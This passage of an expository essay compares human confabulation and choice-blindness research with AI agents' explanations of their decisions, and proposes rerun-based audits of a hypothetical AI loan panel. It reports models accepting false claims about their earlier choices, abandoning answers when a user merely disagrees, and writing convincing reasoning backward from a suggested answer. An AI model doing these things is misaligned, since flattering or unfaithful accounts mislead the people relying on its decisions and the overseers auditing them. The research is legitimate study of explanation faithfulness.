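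On the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports matched the real effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none), but the observers' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. On how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the readers' correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the observers did no better. Each correlation is based on only five facts, so the contrast between intelligence and the other ratings matters more than the exact numbers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

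The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have worked by making the last pair seem sheerer. If so, someone who said "it looked sheerer" was reporting a real part of the cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about the stocking study have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. The effect also appears only across the whole group. Some people who picked the rightmost pair would have picked it wherever it lay, so we can't tell which individuals gave a false reason.

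### The hidden swap

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to test individuals' explanations of their choices. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On some turns, a copy of the other face was hidden behind each photograph. The experimenter slid the copy across and covered the original with a sleeve, so the participant picked up the face they had rejected.

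Each of 120 people judged 15 pairs of faces and explained six of their choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped. The results exclude two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter fumbled it, leaving 354 swaps. Participants showed some sign of noticing 46 of them (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time and quite dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27% at the time.

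Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd. They asked participants who hadn't voiced any suspicion whether they would notice if someone swapped the photographs. Then they described the trick and let anyone who thought they had noticed it pick out the swapped photographs. They counted every correct pick, even from people who also picked photographs that hadn't been swapped. By this generous standard, participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps. Of the people who never noticed one, 84% had said they would. The researchers call this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

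Johansson and colleagues argue that even these detection rates are too high, because anyone who catches one swap starts looking for more, so they also calculated the rates without the turns that followed a person's first detection. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) gives the corrected rates as 8.2% detected at once and 20.4% in all. But this correction can make the rate too low. Suppose each participant is shown three swaps, and half the participants notice every swap while the other half notice none. The corrected rate counts only one swap for each person who notices but three for everyone else, so it falls from 50% to 25%, even though half the participants noticed the first swap. The true rate for unsuspecting people probably lies between the original and corrected figures.

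More than one experiment has found this result. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, 2006) reports an experiment with 80 more people, who noticed 27.5% of the swaps. In an earlier computer version, participants missed 63% of the swaps, even though eye tracking confirmed that they had looked at the faces both before and after choosing.

### Reasons for the wrong face

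Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found almost no differences in hesitation, nervous laughter or length between explanations of choices people had made and explanations of choices they hadn't. The explanations were equally emotional, detailed and confident, and people were no more likely after a swap to say that they had no reason. They questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of cases.

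Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful explanations need special evidence. The similarity between explanations of real and swapped choices gives this idea little support, because true and false statements can sound exactly alike. The explanations were also very short, averaging 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, about the length of "She has a nice smile and kind eyes". Differences would be hard to detect in so little text.

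The content of people's reasons is more informative than the way they expressed them. Some people gave a reason that fitted only the face in their hand, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. That can't have been the reason for their original choice. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. These people seem to have kept their original reason, even though they hadn't noticed the swap.

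Many explanations fitted both faces. "She has a nice face" could be a reason for choosing either woman, and it might even be the true reason for the original choice. Johansson and colleagues still placed such remarks in categories of confabulation, while acknowledging that the words alone don't show whether a reason was invented. Counting every unnoticed swap as a case of invented reasons therefore includes many answers that may be true. We can be certain a reason was invented only when people named a feature that the face they had originally chosen lacked.

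Some of those people may also have been answering a slightly different question. When Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, they asked participants to look carefully at the photograph and say why they had chosen it. A participant may have thought this meant saying what was attractive about the face in front of them, and dark hair is a good answer to that.

### Jam, tea and opinions

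Faces are hard to put into words, so researchers have tried the swap on other things. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), people chose between two jams or two teas. Researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers before participants sampled their choice again and explained it. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the switch was from cinnamon-apple jam to bitter grapefruit, or from tea that smelled of mango to tea that smelled of the aniseed drink Pernod.

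Experimenters have also tried swapping people's opinions, which would seem harder because people have usually argued for them before. They showed people altered versions of their own answers and reported that some then reversed moral attitudes they had stated moments earlier, or shifted their political attitudes and voting intentions. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) list these studies in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* but doubt that they show blindness. People who don't feel strongly about a question may change their minds when they see a different answer presented as their own.

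There is similar evidence about tastes. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people in some studies came to like the swapped-in option more within seconds. Other experiments have not found this. If the shift is real, giving a false account of a past choice can help to produce a real preference. Someone who defends the grapefruit jam may then prefer it, and their reasons would correctly explain why they like it now, but not why they picked up the first jar.

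### Noticing and saying nothing

All these detection rates depend on people speaking up. Grassi and colleagues suspected that many participants notice a swap and keep quiet, so they built a computer version that gave people more chances to reveal what they knew. In the first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs 30 times. On eight of those turns, the computer then spent five seconds showing them the photograph they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen, before they explained their choice. A camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, participants picked out the pairs they thought the computer had swapped.

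Participants reported 56% of the swaps during the experiment. Afterwards, they identified 115 of the 138 swaps they clearly hadn't reported, and they rarely picked a pair that the computer hadn't swapped. Ten participants reported none of the swaps during the experiment but later identified almost seven of the eight on average. Nine of the ten explained that they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. One of the ten had reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for choosing the photograph anyway.

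Eight of those ten said they had given reasons for the photograph they hadn't chosen. They knew it was the wrong one and gave a justification because someone had asked for one, so this wasn't confabulation, which has to be sincere.

The second experiment is closer to the original, because 23 people chose between grey photographs of women's faces. They reported 60% of the swaps at the time, but afterwards picked out only 20 of the 68 they hadn't reported. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of all unreported swaps, but the figure was 83% for colour photographs and 29% for faces. Some of this gap may arise because people remember unfamiliar faces poorly, and so can notice a swap but later forget which face it involved.

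Participants' pupils widened after swaps in both experiments, including swaps that nobody reported. This doesn't show whether people noticed the unreported swaps, because a brain can respond to a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it, and the size of the response didn't predict whether a person would report the swap. The participants' own statements are better evidence, at least for the colour photographs. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything special, before telling them about the trick, 30 of the 41 mentioned the swaps.

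When Johansson and colleagues asked the same kind of question in 2005, whether anything had seemed odd, it revealed only one more detection before they moved on to further questions. Either far fewer people had silently noticed the card trick, or they were much more reluctant to say so. Grassi and colleagues point out that a participant who complains about a card is practically accusing the person across the table of cheating, which is harder than complaining about a computer. Someone who remembers choosing the other face may also sensibly conclude that they remember wrongly, because photographs don't normally change on their way across a table.

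The number of swaps also complicates the comparison. People in the computer experiments saw eight swaps and became more likely to report them as they went on. In the photograph experiment, only 10 of the 41 people reported the first swap at the time, although 31 identified it later.

Johansson and colleagues had anticipated part of this dispute. Some researchers hold that we should call an influence unconscious only if the most sensitive available test finds no awareness of it, since a weak test makes people look less aware than they are. Johansson and colleagues accepted that people would have caught more swaps if asked "did the face change?" after every choice, and were sure that most people told to look for swaps would spot them immediately. They preferred to wait for people to mention a swap because ordinary conversations don't include such tests. That is a fair way to study what people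 will say when they suspect nothing, but it doesn't measure how much they know.

### How much people cared

Perhaps people miss swaps because they barely preferred one option to the other. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, participants reported more swaps when they had been confident in their choices. One participant said of a pair of photographs, "It was a 50:50 decision." In the second experiment, participants were also less likely to report a swap when the two faces were similarly attractive. Johansson and colleagues had found no effect of similarity, but they had measured how alike the faces looked, not how close they were in attractiveness.

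Dark hair is not a true reason for choosing a blonde woman, even if a weak preference makes it less surprising that a participant missed the swap. Few participants said they had no real preference, though they could have.

The evidence on stakes is mixed. Grassi and colleagues offered one group a better chance of winning a €50 voucher for choosing well, but this did not clearly change how many swaps they reported. Both groups were already highly motivated, so the experiment was a poor test of whether motivation matters. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports no effect of how personally relevant the choice was. In other studies that Grassi and colleagues cite, however, children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and people caught nearly all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating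 in exams. People also caught more changes to opinions they held strongly.

These findings suggest that people defend the opposite of what they firmly believe less easily than the experiments with faces and jams imply. Choice blindness could still affect decisions about jobs, loans and verdicts, because the person deciding may have very little at stake even when the decision matters greatly to the person it affects.

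### Remembering before explaining

Petitmengin and colleagues tested whether people could recall more about how they made a choice if they had help. They used the photographs from the 2006 experiment and again swapped three of the 15 choices. For two of the three, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way, and participants noticed about as few swaps as before. For the other, the experimenter handed back the photograph face down and began a long, guided interview about the moment of choosing. The experimenter asked, for example, what participants had been seeing, hearing and feeling, and steered them away from general opinions and justifications. Participants detected 80% of these swaps.

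The interview changed several things at once. Participants thought longer about the face they had chosen, and did so before the wrong face could influence their memory. Leaving the photograph face down for a few minutes and asking them to describe it might have worked nearly as well. But forgetting can't fully explain choice blindness, according to another study, *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

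The interviews show that people often remember more about a choice than they mention when asked "why?". But a participant who detects a swap may still not know the reasons for their choice. They may remember choosing the woman with short hair and be wrong about whether her hair influenced them. To check the reasons, researchers need an independent measure of what influenced the choice.

### People who get it right

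Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, obtained such a measure from a long series of choices. Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent, each with nine attributes, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The standard model of such choices gives each home a value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where x is the home's score on an attribute and w is the weight that the person gives to that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen has a value of 0.375 + 0.18 = 0.555. It beats a home that scores 0.3 and 1.0, which has a value of 0.425. After enough choices, a researcher can work backwards to the weights. Many people use shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute, so Morris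 and colleagues fitted models of those too.

They then asked participants how much each attribute had mattered. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights inferred from a person's choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of choices between homes. In a study of choices between films, it was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82.

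These participants also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test. Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to infer the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers knew something that observers could not learn from shared theories or the visible choices. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, which suggests that the choosers weren't relying on memories of earlier choices instead of looking inward. The choosers were also more accurate than experts expected. When 147 decision scientists predicted the average correlation for homes, their mean guess was 0.44.

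The task gave participants a good chance of knowing what influenced their choices. They saw the attributes in a table, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The questions also covered only those nine attributes, so participants didn't have to notice an unexpected influence, such as where a pair of stockings lay on a table.

In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested odder influences by giving 727 people tasks designed to produce 11 well-known biases, including the halo effect, in which liking someone makes their other qualities seem better. People's reports of how much each bias had affected them correlated at 0.3 to 0.45 with its actual effect. Even at 0.45, the reports account for only about a fifth of the variation in how strongly people were affected. People know less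 about such influences than about how much they cared about the size of a home, but more than the stocking study suggests.

### When to believe a reason

Someone who misses a swap and defends the wrong face shows that people can make up reasons to fit an outcome. This doesn't show that their original reason was false, because the experiment never tests it. Suppose a man thinks he is choosing a woman for her earrings, then receives the other photograph and praises that woman's hair. We can't tell from his praise whether the earrings had drawn him to the first woman. To find out, a researcher would have to show similar people the same two faces without the earrings and see whether fewer of them chose her.

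Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about their reasons quite often. They thought a report would be accurate when the real cause was easy to notice and a plausible reason for the choice, and when few other plausible causes competed with it. For example, a person who dislikes a stranger for hitting them will give the right reason. They expected errors when the real cause was the order in which people saw things, a comparison with whatever came just before, or something that didn't happen, such as a friendly greeting. They also expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time.

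Suppose a human loan officer, rather than a panel of agents, refuses the decorator's application. The lender has trained the officer to weigh income, and the monthly figures are in the file. If the officer says straight afterwards that unstable income was the main reason, the decorator has fairly good grounds to believe it. Whether the officer looked inward or remembered the lender's rules doesn't matter to her, as long as the officer followed them. But the officer probably can't say whether the decorator's file looked worse because it came after an unusually strong one. And if she asks three months later, when the officer has only the refusal letter to go on, the officer is much like someone holding a photograph and explaining why they must have chosen it.

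## Are AI agents' explanations like human confabulation?

An agent that has to explain an earlier decision is in much the same position as that loan officer. It works from the text of its earlier message, and it can write a convincing explanation whether or not that message gives the real reason. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares such explanations to those of Gazzaniga's interpreter and of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, but cautions against thinking of models as people. Researchers have now tried both of the main experimental designs from the human studies on models, which makes it easier to judge how close the comparison is.

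Researchers planted a hidden cause in split-brain patients by flashing a command to one hemisphere. The hint experiments described earlier do something similar with models. In the loan case, a test could use the unlogged instruction to prefer refusal as the hidden cause and check whether agent C's messages mention it.

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers swap the outcome instead. Here the lender would wait until C had approved the loan, then tell C that it had refused and ask why. If C replied that the income was too unstable, the lender would learn that C can give reasons for a refusal it never made, but not whether its original reasons for approving were genuine. This mainly tests explanations that agents write after the verdict, such as a summary for the decorator, while planting a cause can also test the messages they write before it.

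### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between two responses, and sometimes have language models make those choices instead. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the choices of both human and model judges. In the human experiment, 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, a new page showed the response they had picked and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

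Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. Wu used language models to sort the justifications by what they referred to, then checked the results by hand.

| What the justification referred to | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 |
| The response the person had chosen | 69 |
| The response on the page | 42 |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 |

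Only the 42 justifications in the third row look like clear confabulation. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page instead showed the answer that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information" about brightness. The 69 justifications in the second row may well be true accounts of the original choice. Some people also noticed the swaps but said nothing, as in Grassi and colleagues' experiments. Nine participants who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

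Wu then gave 200 pairs to 15 models from eight providers. Each model chose a response from each pair and gave its reasons. The next message told the model that it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive" and preferred B, which tried to steer the conversation towards practical steps. When told that it had preferred A, it described A as "focused, clear, and relevant" and wrote that B went off on a tangent.

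Most of the models did far better than the people, but they had an easier task because their earlier choice and reasons were still in the prompt. The people had no such record. Wu therefore ran a version in which the models first gave their choice without reasons. Four models then accepted significantly more false attributions, including DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly all of them, and one became less likely to accept them.

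Wu concludes that some models catch the false attribution by comparing it with their earlier text, while others go back to the responses themselves. But even in this version the prompt contained the model's choice, so DeepSeek-R1 could have looked up the letter it had picked. It may have noticed the false attribution and accepted it to agree with the user, which would make "blindness" the wrong word. The participants who knew they had the wrong photograph and gave reasons for it anyway behaved similarly.

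Another of Wu's conditions shows how readily these models defer. The user stated the model's choice correctly, said that the other response was much better, and suggested that it reconsider. Among the 13 models that received this correct version of the prompt, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. The models knew what they had chosen but gave it up when a user disagreed without offering an argument. They may have lost little by switching, since it was often debatable which response was better. Wu's human participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time.

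Agent C's change of mind on the loan panel is closer to this condition than to the swap. Nobody misled C about its first answer, which the log records as an approval. But C may have given way to two peers and then written a paragraph about income to justify its new answer.

### Reasons for a random choice

An agent's answer can also result from the software's random draw among the words the model rates as likely. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a guessing game with two open models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, to show what happens to explanations after such a draw.

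The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option it had chosen, the model gave answers spread across all ten. The text up to that question was the same in every run, so the model's internal state was the same too. Nothing could have distinguished a run that would later answer "3" from one that would answer "7", so the model had no secret choice to report. The models tested could retain a choice they had been given. When the prompt said that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

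Shkolnikov then had the software draw a choice from the model's probabilities and put it into the conversation. The models went on to favour that choice in about 99% of cases, and when asked why they had chosen it, they gave reasons for whichever option had been drawn. In another version, the prompt supplied both a choice, option 8, and a reason, that it was even-numbered, and the models repeated that reason. They seem to use a recorded reason if there is one, and otherwise supply one that fits.

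The game is an extreme case, because a person would also struggle to say why they had picked one number out of ten. A loan file, by contrast, contains facts that can push a model strongly one way. If C refuses the decorator in 95 of 100 runs, her unstable income may explain almost all of the refusals. If it refuses her in 55 of 100, her income may explain why refusal was possible, but nothing in the file explains why one run ended in refusal and another in approval. C's paragraph about income could read the same in both cases, which would make the second decision look more settled than it was.

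### How a model says it adds

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a model's account of a calculation with the calculation itself. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers found two parallel processes. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

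Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do arithmetic in whatever way produced right answers. This is very close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The model's explanation is a widely shared theory of how to add, which anyone who had been to school could have given without looking inside the model.

The example is only one sum on an older model, and Anthropic says its method captures just a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. The model may also have treated the question as a request to show its working, and the school method does justify the answer 95, however the model reached it.

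The same research also found faithful explanations. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the researchers could see that step in its internal computation. When the prompt for a harder problem included a suggested answer, the model sometimes worked backward from that answer to find steps that would lead to it. Anthropic warns that such made-up reasoning can be very convincing.

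### Can a model report what happens inside it?

People are sometimes right about their reasons, as the experiments on choosing homes showed. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They trained the models on the choices of 100 invented characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. The researchers gave each character random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training text contained the choices but never the weights.

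The researchers then had each model make new choices and estimated its weights from them. In separate conversations, where the model couldn't see those choices, they asked how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models' reports weren't based on common sense about what people want in a flat. Training the models to report other characters' weights raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the figures for people choosing homes.

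This is good evidence that a model can describe how it tends to decide. It doesn't show that the model observed a decision as it happened, because training may also have taught it a description of its preferences. The method would be most useful to the lender across many files. The lender could ask C how much weight it gives to unstable income, then check the answer against C's decisions. That still wouldn't show whether two votes for refusal had swayed C in the decorator's case.

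Researchers can also insert a state into a model's activations, where it never appears as text. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asking whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 runs with nothing added, no released model claimed to detect anything.

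One of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. The researchers forced the model to answer "bread" after an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually answered that the word was an accident. When they first planted the pattern for "bread" in its activations, it more often answered that it had meant the word, and made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind. The model seems to have checked the word against its earlier activations rather than only rereading the text, but a planted pattern could make that check give the wrong result.

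Noticing that something is odd is easier than knowing what it is. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported that someone had altered their activations, although nobody had. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models could tell that something had happened but could not reliably identify the planted concept, and tended to name common, concrete things instead. Similarly, the split-brain patient who blamed the experimenter felt upset without knowing why.

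*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports the closest match to P.S. The researchers planted a state associated with pain in a model. The state changed what the model did, and they could still read it at the point where the model formed its answer. When they asked about the state in various ways, the model reported it no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. With training, the model learned to name the state without error, so the information was available.

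Some of this silence may be learned reluctance. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, suppressing the activations that lead a model to refuse requests improved detection by about 50%. Reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because models also fail at simple yes-or-no questions. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asked eight open models whether their own computation had changed, and none did better than chance. One model always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence shifted slightly when the researchers had changed its computation.

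Even a high score on an introspection test can mean less than it seems to. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. A 32-billion-parameter model from the OLMo family, which had no training as a chatbot, named the right sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. But a simple detector could find the right sentence 37.2% of the time in the same network before any training at all. The disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, and a model could detect it without any broader view of its own workings. The model's score also fell to 37.7% when the researchers disturbed a different layer.

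*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on whether models have special access to their own states mixed. That seems right, and the results differ partly because the experiments used different tasks. Models are fairly good at describing their stable preferences, but less reliable at reporting states that researchers plant in them. An auditor of the loan panel needs to know whether an agent can tell when its peers' votes, not their arguments, swayed it, but none of these experiments tested that.

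### What juries do with a first vote

A jury is a closer match for a panel of AI agents than a split-brain patient or a shopper acting alone, because jurors start with different views, talk, and often have to agree. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct their first votes. Citing this and other work, *Jury Research in America* reports that the first-ballot majority eventually wins in about 90% of cases. As Waters and Hans recount in *A Jury of One*, Kalven and Zeisel concluded that deliberation was not a significant element in jury decisions. They compared it to developing a film, which brings out a picture that is already there.

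Later research supports the link between first votes and verdicts but gives deliberation a larger role. Waters and Hans, who drew on data from nearly 3,500 jurors, report that about 6% of criminal juries fail to reach a verdict. In *Hung Juries*, a researcher on a National Center for State Courts project writes that deliberation has a "profound effect" on the outcome. The team was amazed at how often real juries follow the plot of *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror who doubts a defendant's guilt wins over the other eleven. The researcher writes that this happened in more than 12% of the trials in which a large majority first favoured conviction.

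These findings are compatible, because a majority that wins nine times in ten still loses or deadlocks in the tenth. Even when the majority wins, deliberation may have had a large effect. A jury that splits 9 to 3 for conviction can't convict unanimously until three people change their votes. *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials* describes one such shift in Washington, DC. In drug cases there with minority defendants, Black jurors were less likely than white jurors to vote for conviction on the first ballot, but not on the last.

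Kalven and Zeisel's inference has the same weakness as comparing a panel's first answers with its verdict. Strong evidence could produce both a large first majority and a conviction, and researchers can't have the same jurors decide again without talking. Jurors may also have influenced one another before they first voted, much as early speakers influence later ones when AI agents take turns.

Finding out why jurors changed their votes is harder still. *War and Peace in the Jury Room* (Sundby, 2011) used jurors' own accounts to study how majorities win over holdouts when juries decide on a death sentence. Such accounts are valuable evidence of what jurors said to one another, but weaker evidence of why a holdout gave in, because someone who was tired and outnumbered may sincerely remember being persuaded.

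The first majority also usually prevailed among the AI panels in Batra and colleagues' experiments. It prevailed somewhat less often than in juries, but the agents' majorities were only 2 to 1, so a single change of mind could overturn them. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that agents listen better than jurors do. Discussion may also help juries in a way that it often fails to help agents. *Jury Research in America* reports that talking improves jurors' collective recall of the evidence, whereas Wan and colleagues' agents dropped many critical facts from their messages as they debated.

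### Where the comparison breaks down

An explanation is confabulation only if the speaker believes it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests only that models may show a "structural analog" of confabulation, in which plausible explanations have no connection to the real causes. Nobody has established that C believes its paragraph about income the way P.S. apparently believed his remark about the chicken shed. A false reason from C could still be a post hoc rationale, which the speaker doesn't have to believe.

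The way models are trained is another reason to doubt that sincerity is the right idea. Developers reward models for responses that people prefer, but those people see only the text and not the computation behind it, so a false reason that sounds right can earn as much reward as a true one. Errors in these judgements may also be hard to spot. Wu reversed some of the preference labels used to train two scoring models. Reversing about a sixth of the labels halved the reward signal in one model, and reversing about a third halved it in the other. With a tenth of the labels reversed, the usual accuracy measure had barely changed. Wu introduced these errors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels are wrong on real platforms.

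The records also differ. Much of what we know about P.S. comes from remarks that researchers retold years later, and the loan officer may misremember the decorator's file. A log preserves every word that C wrote, in order, which is probably why most of Wu's models rejected a false account of their own choices so easily. But the log may not contain the cause of what C wrote.

In a panel, a reason can also start to matter after an agent has made it up. P.S. had already pointed to the shovel when he explained it, so his explanation couldn't have affected the pointing. But C's paragraph about income may stop A from wavering in the next round, or stop C from switching back. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model tended to stick with an earlier answer when the prompt presented it as the model's own, but not when it was presented as another model's. C's paragraph can therefore affect the next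 round even if it gives a false account of C's decision in this one. Something similar happened to the people who came to like the option they had wrongly defended, but a debate is designed so that every message feeds into the next round.

The human studies are still a good reason not to take a fluent explanation at face value. Both people and models can explain a decision using a plausible theory of how such decisions are usually made, without knowing how this one was made. The studies don't show how often the lender's agents do this.

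The lender can also rerun the discussion, which nobody could do with P.S. Unlike the researchers, who knew about the snow, the lender doesn't know in advance what influenced C, but it can test possible causes by removing first the argument about income, then the votes for refusal, and then both.

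## What would make a transcript reliable enough to use as an explanation?

Before relying on a transcript, the lender needs to know how often the panel would reach the same verdict without parts of the discussion. It can find out by rerunning the panel with those parts removed, but it has to arrange to keep the prompts and models before the panel first meets, because nobody can reconstruct a lost prompt or a retired model afterwards.

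### Auditing one verdict

An audit of a single verdict could go as follows:

1. Save each agent's first answer before the agent reads any other, and seal it so that nobody can alter it. Save the application file, the agents' instructions, the model version, the message labels and the decision rule as well.
2. Rerun the discussion unchanged from those first answers, to see how often it ends in the same verdict.
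3. Rerun it as a no-peer control, without the peer messages.
4. Replace one argument with neutral text of about the same length, leave the agent's vote in place, and rerun from that point. Do the same for the other arguments, then for combinations of them.
5. Swap the author labels on the messages without changing the wording, and rerun.
6. Run every version the same number of times and report how often each one ends in the original verdict.

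If the agents always choose the highest-scoring word, the second step can also expose faults in the software. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai intervened in a discussion only after an unaltered rerun had reproduced the log exactly, because otherwise they couldn't have distinguished the effect of their change from a fault in the replay. If the agents choose words partly at random, the lender has to compare rates across repeated runs instead.

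Removing an argument takes more than deleting it once. If the lender deletes A's point about unstable income from one round, A can read the file and make the same point in the next. B also took up the point after A made it. The software therefore has to remove the argument from every message, including new ones, before the other agents read it. The lender should also run a version in which another model has paraphrased every message. If paraphrasing alone changes the verdict, the panel is sensitive to wording, and the other edits will be hard to interpret. If the agents can influence one another through anything besides text, editing their messages won't test that influence.

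Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, give a reason to test the messages that look unimportant too, even though skipping them would save money. They studied a search agent that answered 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. For each of 23,322 documents shown to the agent, they measured how much the document alone helped a fresh reader answer the question. They then deleted the document and reran the search from that point to see whether the agent gave a worse answer, made a worse next search or needed more turns.

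The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.026. The fresh reader judged about 36% of the documents useless, but the agent did worse without them. For one question, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage naming the governor, Linda Lingle, didn't mention her party, but the agent needed her name for its next search.

The fresh reader's scores were unevenly spread, which weakens the correlation figure, though a different measure of apparent usefulness still put 27% of the documents in this group. The study also used one small model and deleted documents rather than messages from peers. But a remark in a debate could easily work the same way, by prompting another agent to look at a different part of the file.

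### The loan panel, with invented numbers

Suppose the lender refuses an application only if all three agents refuse, and sends any other case to a human underwriter. In the invented figures below, each version has 20 runs, all starting from the two refusals and one approval in the decorator's original log.

| What the agents read in the discussion (invented figures) | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
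| Peer messages, unchanged | 19 |
| No peer messages | 2 |
| Peer messages, paraphrased | 19 |
| Income argument replaced | 18 |
| Missed-payment argument replaced | 18 |
| Both arguments replaced, votes kept | 9 |
| Author labels swapped | 17 |

The discussion mattered, since the panel refused the loan 19 times with peer messages and only twice without them. But the panel still refused 18 times out of 20 when nobody made the income argument, so that argument did not decide the case.

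The argument may still have had an effect. With only 20 runs of each version, it could plausibly have raised the refusal rate by as much as 25 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 15. If the true rates were 95% and 90%, the lender would need about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But even the lowest plausible refusal rate without the income argument is about 70%, so the lender can fairly tell the decorator that the panel would probably have refused her without it.

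The label swap produced two fewer refusals, which could easily be chance. False alarms also become more likely as the lender tests more messages. If it tests ten messages that have no effect and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, it has about a 40% chance of wrongly concluding that at least one affected the decision. So the lender should choose its edits in advance and repeat any surprising result with fresh runs.

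### Removing arguments together

Replacing both arguments cut the refusals from 19 to 9, so the arguments did matter, but either one was nearly enough on its own. Nine refusals is still more than the two in the control, which suggests that the votes themselves also had some influence.

Shapley values are a common way to divide an effect between causes that overlap like this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share a team's winnings among its members. In the loan case, the investigator adds the arguments one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the number of refusals when it is added. For n arguments, the value of argument i is

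φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

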